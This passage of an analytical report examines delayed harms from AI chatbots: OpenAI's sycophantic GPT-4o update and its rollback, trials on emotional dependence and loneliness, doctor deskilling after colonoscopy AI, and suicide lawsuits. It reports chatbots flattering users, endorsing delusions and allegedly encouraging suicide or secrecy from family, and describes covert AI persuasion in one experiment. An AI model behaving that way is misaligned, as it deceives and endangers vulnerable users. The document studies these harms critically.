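| Small A/B test | Ratings, preferences between replies and usage among a small number of users | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
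| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the launch process | None |

An A/B test gives some users the new version while others keep the old one, and compares the two groups. The winning version, which staff called HH, came from a large set of candidates. Picking a winner this way adds to the risk, because if some candidates flatter more than others and users like flattery, the test will tend to select one that flatters more.

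The expert testers' warning is the most disputed part of the story. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. Either way, OpenAI knew some of its specialists had doubts, but released the update because users in the A/B test liked it.

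Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule its testers. That mistake is easier to see in hindsight. A company that cancelled a release whenever some testers felt uneasy would release very little, and "slightly off" is a vague objection to weigh against good test results. OpenAI had less excuse for not having a sycophancy test. Its own guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. With such a test, the testers could have supported their impression with a number.

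### Approval as the endpoint of a trial

A drug trial's *endpoint* is the outcome it measures to judge success. In the fialuridine trial, the endpoint was the level of hepatitis B virus, which was falling while the drug poisoned the patients. OpenAI's A/B test had a similar weakness, because it measured whether people liked a reply and came back, while the feared harm was in what they would later believe and do.

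User approval is a worse endpoint for a chatbot than virus levels were for fialuridine. Fialuridine suppressed the virus and damaged mitochondria through separate effects, so a good virus result at least gave no false reassurance about the liver. With a sycophantic chatbot, the same flattery can produce both the high rating and the harm. Someone who is becoming dependent on the chatbot will also return more often, which counts as a success. Because both measures can rise along with the harm, adding more users to the test only makes the company more certain of the wrong answer.

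Later experiments support this concern. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. An A/B test that recorded only reply ratings, trust and willingness to return would have favoured the sycophantic version.

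Part of that difference may have come from the other chatbot, since criticism can make people humbler. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot for comparison and found, in a test with 1,099 people, that a single sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. So it is unclear how much flattery alone distorts people's judgement of a quarrel. The evidence that people like flattery is stronger. When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to continue with.

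Real conversations show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude. In rare cases, the conversations undermined users' ability to make their own decisions, and those users at first rated the conversations positively.

### What a few days of use could not show

Users noticed the change in ChatGPT's tone within hours because they remembered how it had written the week before. VentureBeat reported complaints that the chatbot praised bad ideas and supported delusions and destructive ideas. As with Tay, the complaints were about the replies and did not measure their effects on people. OpenAI did not say in either of its explanations that it had followed any users to see whether their beliefs, decisions or health had changed.

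Not all users objected. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions about ChatGPT and found serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9 percent of them. Some people worried that constant validation encouraged users to cut off friends and relatives. Others valued the chatbot as therapy they could afford or reach. A few lost motivation when they realised that their confidence in their work had rested on flattery, a harm that appears only once the user stops believing the chatbot.

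The best evidence on slower effects comes from the main experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those assigned to a chatbot used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version for 12 conversations about personal problems. These involved doubtful choices, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where uncritical support could do damage. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for users of the neutral version. Users of the sycophantic version were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

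These effects are small. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ in emotional well-being or in time spent with other people. Of the experiment's four main outcomes, only the preference for advice from AI clearly changed, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The chatbots ran on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 with special instructions, so the results don't measure what the April update did. They do make it unlikely that a few weeks of flattery seriously harm the average user. A study of this size could still miss rare, severe harm, and nobody knows whether the small effects grow over months.

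### The version that OpenAI restored

The version that OpenAI restored was still sycophantic. It dated from late March and was known inside the company as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those included GG. OpenAI chose it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI also kept a revised system prompt, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the next main model, acknowledges that such instructions have less effect than further training.

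GPT-4o then remained the default for another 100 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August. That is at least 20 times as long as people had used the withdrawn update. If sycophancy does harm slowly, the milder version may have done more harm through longer use. The two versions' effects would also be very difficult to separate. A person who became unwell in May had probably used the milder version, then the withdrawn update, then the milder version again, and OpenAI had left no comparison group on a less sycophantic model.

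Signs of a slower harm had appeared before the update. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and not yet for psychological distress. A family that later sued OpenAI over their son's suicide says his conversations with ChatGPT about suicide date from the same month. OpenAI responded to public mockery of the update in two days, but did not release a default model that pushed back against delusions until August.

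### Sycophancy tests since the rollback

In its second explanation, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems of behaviour or personality block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It has since done at least some of this. In its *Model Release Notes* for January 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made one model's default personality more conversational. According to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, the company made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it was too formal, and internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

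OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users. This large improvement suggests that much sycophancy had remained after the rollback. But a model trained to lower a score may learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the score detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that subtler flattery is better for now but warns that it becomes more dangerous when people stop noticing it. Subtler flattery would also take longer to find, because the public outcry that ended HH depended on the flattery being obvious.

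Sycophancy was still a problem at another developer a year later. Anthropic examined about 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. Its automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of those in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). In conversations about relationships, the chatbot usually has only one person's account. After Anthropic changed its training data, the rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance halved between two versions of its Opus model.

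OpenAI has also begun to test for slower harms. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests of emotional reliance, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improved results on such tests for users under 18. These tests still score a model's replies rather than their effects on people.

OpenAI's measures of success have changed less clearly. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company promised to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked a reply in the moment, but still counted people coming back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

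A/B tests could be much better at detecting gradual harm, because they already have the comparison group that most releases lack. OpenAI could keep a random group on the older model for several weeks and ask both groups about their friendships, decisions and mood. About 400 people in each group would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in social satisfaction as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, the main drawback would be the delay.

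## Emotional dependence and loss of skill among people who use AI

Several research groups have run the longer comparisons that OpenAI left out of its A/B tests. They had people use a chatbot for up to four weeks, then asked about their moods, their friendships and how attached to it they had become. The trials had conflicting results on loneliness, but in several of them people enjoyed the conversations and were no better off a few weeks later.

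*Emotional dependence* on a chatbot means feeling a need for it and distress at being without it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored this from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) asked people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Neither score is a diagnosis. Heavy use is not the same as dependence, because a programmer can work with a chatbot all day and feel no distress when it goes offline. Sadness at parting doesn't prove harm, since people also miss good friends. To find out whether the attachment is harmful, researchers have to measure other outcomes, such as loneliness and time spent with family and friends.

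### How the appeal faded while attachment grew

Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted chatbots that differed only in how much they behaved like a friend. They started with Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, and trained a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations as it writes. Adding the vector made the model joke, describe feelings and experiences of its own, and show interest in the user's life, while subtracting it made the replies cold and formal. By varying the vector's strength and sign, they made five versions, ranging from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking.

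The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. They also assigned some people to talk about emotional and personal matters and others about British politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

After each conversation, the daily users rated how engaging the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions then fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19, so by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to four points. Participants found both kinds about equally helpful throughout.

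Attachment, by contrast, grew. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Compared with users of the relationship-avoiding versions, users of the relationship-seeking ones reported sadness six points higher over the whole month and ended it about six points more interested in future AI companionship. Yet users of every version felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, so the growing attachment doesn't seem to reflect an improving friendship.

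A developer who compared these versions in one session would have picked a relationship-seeking one without seeing the attachment it produced. The moderately relationship-seeking version was the most engaging of the five and produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already just over halfway from the unmodified Llama to that version.

A month of the same ratings would not have changed the developer's choice, because the relationship-seeking versions were still four points ahead in the twentieth session. If that lead had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have taken more than six weeks in total to disappear. Asking users about attachment would have given a warning much sooner. The gap in sadness between users of the two kinds of chatbot widened by only about a point a week, so most of it had probably opened by the end of the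 first week.

The rise in sadness over the month is harder to interpret than the gap, because most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. It may have been a reaction to the approaching end rather than a steady build-up. At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single conversation. But on average, people said goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions no more often than to the relationship-avoiding ones.

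Individuals also differed in ways the averages don't show. About 23 percent of the daily users came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of developing dependency. This pattern appeared in roughly 25 percent of people who used a relationship-seeking version and 21 percent of those who used a relationship-avoiding one, or one extra person for every 23 users. The difference is modest, and the pattern consists of two trends over four weeks, which is far from addiction.

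The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood slightly more right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, emotional health was the same with both kinds of chatbot (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which combined loneliness and contact with other people, was also about the same. On average, a month with the relationship-seeking versions left people more attached, with no measurable benefit or harm to their emotional or social health.

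### Whether a month of conversations makes people lonelier

Kirk's random assignment compared chatbots with one another, so it can't tell us whether people would have been better off with none. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, tested this in France. They asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice, and the other half to carry on as usual. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, compared a supportive chatbot with a fellow student and with keeping a journal. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, studied companion chatbots, which companies design for friendship or romance. The results look contradictory:

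| Trial | Length and participants | Comparison | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One session | Talking to a person, watching videos or doing nothing | Lower, by about as much as after talking to a person |
| De Freitas and colleagues | One week | A control group | Lower |
| Li and colleagues | Two weeks, 296 first-term students | Texting another student, or keeping a journal | No lower, though it fell among those texting a student |
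| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks, 2,028 British adults | Relationship-seeking against relationship-avoiding versions | No clear difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days, 12,365 French adults | Carrying on as usual | Higher |

Timing explains some of the disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness before and after people used the chatbot, which is the right way to detect immediate relief. But someone can feel less lonely every evening after talking to a chatbot and still have fewer dinners with friends by the end of the month. In a milder version of this pattern, the chatbot in Li's trial reduced students' negative mood, but two weeks later they were no less lonely.

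The alternative to the chatbot also matters. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Li's chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. After the trial, the students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine, and those with the chatbot were less likely to. Evidently, few students came to depend on the chatbot in two weeks, even though it was very supportive.

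First-term students have hundreds of possible friends nearby, while an isolated person of 85 may have none. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026, in *Fortune*) mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. This is weak evidence by itself, because people often join such programmes when they feel at their worst and then improve anyway. But it is plausible that a chatbot helps more when it doesn't replace time with friends.

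#### The French trial

The trial by Fréget and colleagues is the strongest evidence of harm. By the end, people who had daily personal conversations with AI were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often and saw less of friends and family. Yet they rated their AI conversations as pleasant. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong brooding or strengthen a grievance, leaving people less inclined to go out or call someone.

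A trial this large can detect effects too small for anyone to notice in their own life. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the trial's registration, planned for 8,000 people to complete it and calculated that this would be enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 52nd. Consistently adverse results from 12,365 people are therefore good evidence that the average effect is real, but not that it is large. A small average effect can also include serious harm to a few people.

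Another difficulty is that Fréget's control group had no daily task. Thinking about one's problems every day for a month might make people gloomier even if they wrote in a notebook, and the comparison can't separate this from the effect of the AI. Kirk's trial partly addresses this because it assigned the subject of conversation at random. People who talked to the chatbot about emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation. The difference may therefore mean that discussing politics helped a little while discussing emotional matters had no effect.

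Participants in the French trial also knew which group they were in, and many would never have chosen to confide in an AI. In Kirk's survey of participants before the trial, a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 percent did so daily. The French result therefore applies best to ordinary people who start confiding in an AI because someone suggests it, while the people most at risk may be those who start on their own.

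### Why heavy users look worse

The trial by Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI shows how hard it is to learn about people who choose to use a chatbot a lot. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of using ChatGPT (typing, talking to a neutral voice or talking to a more expressive one) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked).

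The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who talked to ChatGPT ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent. A later version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The original result was weak because the adjustment loses much of the benefit of random assignment. People spent 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one, but only 4.4 typing, so the adjustment compares someone who types for six minutes, a keener user than average, with someone who talks for six minutes, a fairly typical one.

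The other main result is still in the later version. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever group they were in. Average use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. The extra time may have caused these differences, or lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's scores early in the trial. This helps account for people who were lonely from the start, but not for people whose lives got worse during the month. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants lose a partner or close friend in the second week, and 60 of them turn to the chatbot and become heavy users, while 90 of the other 900 become heavy users for unrelated reasons. Then 40 percent of the heavy users have just lost someone, compared with about 5 percent of the light users. The heavy users will be lonelier on average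 even if the chatbot has no effect.

The adjustment for dependence also has a problem, because participants first answered the questions about dependence after a week of using the chatbot. Their average score was then low, at 1.45 out of 5. But anyone who had become attached in the first few days would already have scored high, and the analysis would have counted that attachment as part of their baseline.

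Fang and colleagues also had no control group without a chatbot. Across all participants, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. They point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The French trial avoids this problem because its control group lived through the same four weeks of winter.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, which let them check whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. When people's use of chatbots for company went up, they later reported more emotional isolation in answer to a single question. The newsletter selfctrl, in *can chatbots cure loneliness*, gives the interval as four months. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later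 used chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

These results are compatible. Loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then make some of them a little lonelier. The broader measure is also more stable, so it may be slow to show a change that appears within months in answers to a blunt question. But answers to a single question are noisy, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. They also had no control over who used chatbots, so a bereavement or a move to a new city could still have caused both the use and the isolation.

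A trial that randomly assigned people to five or 30 minutes of chatbot use a day would deal with this better than any statistical adjustment. It would be hard to run for a year, because people would get bored with the instructions and many in the low-use group would go over their limit. The evidence so far therefore comes from randomized trials lasting about a month and observational studies lasting a year.

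### From four weeks to a year

Extending a four-week trend in a straight line soon gives implausible results. In Kirk's trial, sadness at parting rose by 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale. At that rate, an average user would reach the top of the scale in about seven months. The rise would have to level off before then, and four weeks of data can't show where. If the rise was mostly a reaction to the trial ending, it might have stopped as soon as people got their chatbot back.

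A finding of no harm after four weeks is also hard to extend to longer periods, as the 28-day fialuridine trial showed. Friendships may take months to weaken. Somebody who talks to a chatbot instead of phoning a friend loses little in the first month, because the friend still phones them. After a year of unreturned calls, the friend may have stopped calling. Kirk's trial would not have detected this decline even if it had already begun, because the trial measured how much people saw their friends, not whether those friends were losing patience.

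Kirk's trial could also have missed rare harm, because only about 800 people used one of the two relationship-seeking versions. Even if none of them had become severely dependent, the risk within four weeks could still have been as high as 1 in 270, by the rule of three.

However, longer exposure doesn't always have a larger effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open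 conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

One likely reason is that eight weeks of use contained very little persuasion. Most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so they may have seen only a few minutes of covert arguments, while the openly persuasive conversation was entirely about that subject. The length of exposure is therefore a poor measure of the dose. A chatbot that behaves like a friend does so in every conversation, so eight weeks with one would be a much larger dose than eight weeks of covert political persuasion. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, since a chatbot cannot make anyone sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

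The effect of persuasion also fades between conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of one conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If each conversation has an effect *a*, and a fraction *k* of the accumulated effect remains when the next one starts, the total cannot exceed *a*/(1 − *k*). With one persuasive conversation a month, *k* is about 0.4 and the limit is about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. With one a week, *k* is about 0.8 and the limit is about five times the effect of a single conversation.

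An effect that fades at this rate reaches 84 percent of its limit within eight weeks, so a two-month trial would show most of it and a year-long trial would add little. Fialuridine was close to the opposite case, with *k* near 1, because it stayed in patients' DNA. Four weeks of data can therefore be nearly complete or almost worthless, depending on how much of each day's effect lasts.

Nobody knows *k* for attachment to a chatbot. In Kirk's trial, a single conversation had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, while daily conversations had one by the end of the month. Attachment may accumulate over many conversations, or the effect may fade within days and have shown up in the daily users only because their last conversations were still fresh. Asking the daily users again a month after they stopped would distinguish between these explanations.

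### Doctors who had got used to AI

Loss of skill is especially easy to miss because it has no visible effect while the AI does the work. A group of Polish hospitals and clinics offered an unusual chance to look for it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer over several years. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

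At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, the software was on for some days and off for others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, could therefore compare colonoscopies that the same doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after its arrival:

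| Period | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4 percent |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4 percent |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3 percent |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues had expected a small effect at most. They told The Hospitalist that a fall of this size, in several centres and among most of the doctors, "points to a genuine change in behavior".

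There are good reasons for doubt. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre in Britain that workload could explain the fall, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 (republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors with more patients may hurry, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Patients in the second period were somewhat younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result.

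The detection rate with the software on fits Osmani's objection. It was 25.3 percent, lower than the 28.4 percent the same doctors had achieved without any software a few months before. Loss of skill could explain this only if the software did too little to make up for it, but an analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight points. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would have lowered the rates both with and without the software. However, the drop is small enough to be due to chance, so it casts doubt on loss of skill as the explanation without ruling it out.

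Much of the fall also came from a few doctors. The rate dropped by 15.1 points among the five women, from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, which is within the range of chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, as they would if those starting rates had been partly luck. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy as before (0.063 against 0.062). The study therefore doesn't establish that patients were harmed, though it was too small to rule that out.

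If AI did cause the fall, the doctors had probably become less attentive rather than forgotten how to recognise a growth, because three months is very little time to lose an ability acquired over nearly three decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help become less focused and feel less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when the software was on. A lapse of attention might disappear after a few weeks without AI, while a lost skill would need retraining. A trainee who has always had the software may never acquire the skill.

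Individual doctors would have had little chance of noticing a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent in their own results. For a fall of that size to equal two standard deviations, a doctor would need about 420 unaided colonoscopies before the change and another 420 after it. These doctors averaged about 42 each in the first three months, so each set of 420 would take two and a half years. The fall was detectable within three months only in the combined figures for all 19 doctors.

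This harm, if real, would also distort the trials that test the software. These trials usually compare colonoscopies done with and without AI over the same period. In the Polish data, the rate was 22.4 percent without AI and 25.3 percent with it. If using AI had made doctors worse at working without it, part of that gap would reflect their decline, and a greater decline would make the software look more useful.

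Withdrawing a drug ends exposure to it, but when a hospital has to switch off faulty AI software, every patient depends on doctors who may have become less careful while they relied on it. Some practice without the software may not be enough to prevent this. The Polish doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in those procedures fell anyway.

Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without it, in random order. With enough doctors, this would balance out changes in workload and patients. If the periods without AI lasted months instead of single days, researchers could also measure how long a doctor's detection rate takes to recover.

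## Suicides and delusions linked to chatbots, and the search for a cause

The trials of personal chatbot use lasted about a month and were too small to measure any effect on suicide. About nine people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization. At that rate, fewer than 0.1 suicides would be expected among the 12,365 French adults whom Fréget and colleagues followed for 28 days. Most of the evidence on the gravest harms therefore comes from bereaved families who found conversations on a phone or computer, and from the lawsuits that followed.

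### From a death to a lawsuit

In March 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after talking for six weeks with a chatbot on the app Chai, mostly about his fear of climate change. His widow shared the conversations with the press. Chai's founder acknowledged the case and said the company was working to make the chatbot safer.

The best-known early American case is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. In 2023 he left his school basketball team, his grades fell and he began to shut himself in his room, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. His parents found him a tutor and a therapist. His mother, Megan Garcia, discovered his relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, only after he died in February 2024. That October, Axios' *Florida mom sues Character.AI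 over her teen son's death* (2024) reported on her lawsuit, which alleges that he had become emotionally attached to the chatbot and that it urged him to "come home" just before he died.

The lawsuit came eight months after the death. But if the chatbot did cause the harm, the first signs appeared in 2023, so the attribution delay was longer than eight months and included the time when somebody could still have helped him. His parents saw that something was wrong and looked for a cause, but they didn't know about his relationship with the chatbot.

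In October 2025, 20 months after Setzer's death, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 reported by Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The settlement does not establish whether the chatbot caused the death.

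Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for about seven months. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his family. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it, and that he had misused the product. The company acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

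Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and then write something dangerous. The number of good replies is therefore a weak defence, especially if the dangerous ones come late in a conversation, when a user may be most attached or desperate.

#### The states' lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted ChatGPT as safe while knowing it was dangerous. It describes Raine's death among other cases, and mentions two violent attacks whose suspects had reportedly consulted ChatGPT. The legal claims include negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI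 responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects to seek real-world support, according to WZID's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a separate suit against OpenAI. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

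OpenAI also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). An average is a poor guide to the few who may be at risk. If 2 percent of teenagers used ChatGPT for five hours a day and the rest for nine minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

| Lawsuit | Death or crisis | Date of lawsuit | Company's response |
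|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI | February 2024 | October 2024 | Limits on under-18s announced in October 2025, settlement in January 2026 |
| Raine against OpenAI | April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | Parental controls in September 2025, denies responsibility |
| Florida against OpenAI | Several, mostly in 2025 and 2026 | 1 June 2026 | Says its models urged the suspects in two attacks to seek support |
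| Eight states against OpenAI | Many users, over several years | 14 October 2026 | Points to parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers |

OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old in April.

The lawsuits were filed four to eight months after the deaths, but in most cases it probably takes longer to link a death to a chatbot. A family can sue only if it finds the conversations, and nobody will suspect the chatbot if nobody searches the dead person's account. The parents of a 29-year-old woman who died in February 2025 took five months to discover that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. Lawyers are also likely to choose the cases with the clearest records.

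### Why a transcript doesn't settle the cause

A saved conversation is unusually detailed evidence. A family can read exactly what a chatbot wrote and when, whereas doctors in the fialuridine trial had to infer from liver samples what the drug had done. But the transcript can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

With so many users, some suicides are certain to follow chatbot conversations by coincidence. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At the world's average suicide rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year, or 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some would have talked to it shortly before. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1 percent, the yearly total would rise or fall by about 720 deaths. National suicide rates often change by more than 1 percent from one year to the next, so death statistics alone would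 not reveal either effect.

Psychosis has a background rate too. It often begins in the late teens or twenties, when many people also use chatbots heavily. People who are already unwell may also seek out a chatbot because it is always available and will keep discussing the same subject. Bipolar disorder can cause delusions without any chatbot use. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with the disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

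However, an earlier illness is not a complete defence. It may be the real cause of the harm, but it may also make someone more susceptible to the product, as heart disease did for people taking rofecoxib. If a chatbot harmed only people with bipolar disorder, the right response would be to protect them. OpenAI's point about Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts has the same weakness, since those thoughts may have made him more susceptible to the chatbot.

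A lawsuit filed in November 2025 describes a case similar to a patient stopping a drug and then resuming it. A 48-year-old man went into hospital with delusions that the suit attributes to ChatGPT, later started using it again, and died by suicide in August 2025. But he had also stopped therapy, which could explain the relapse equally well.

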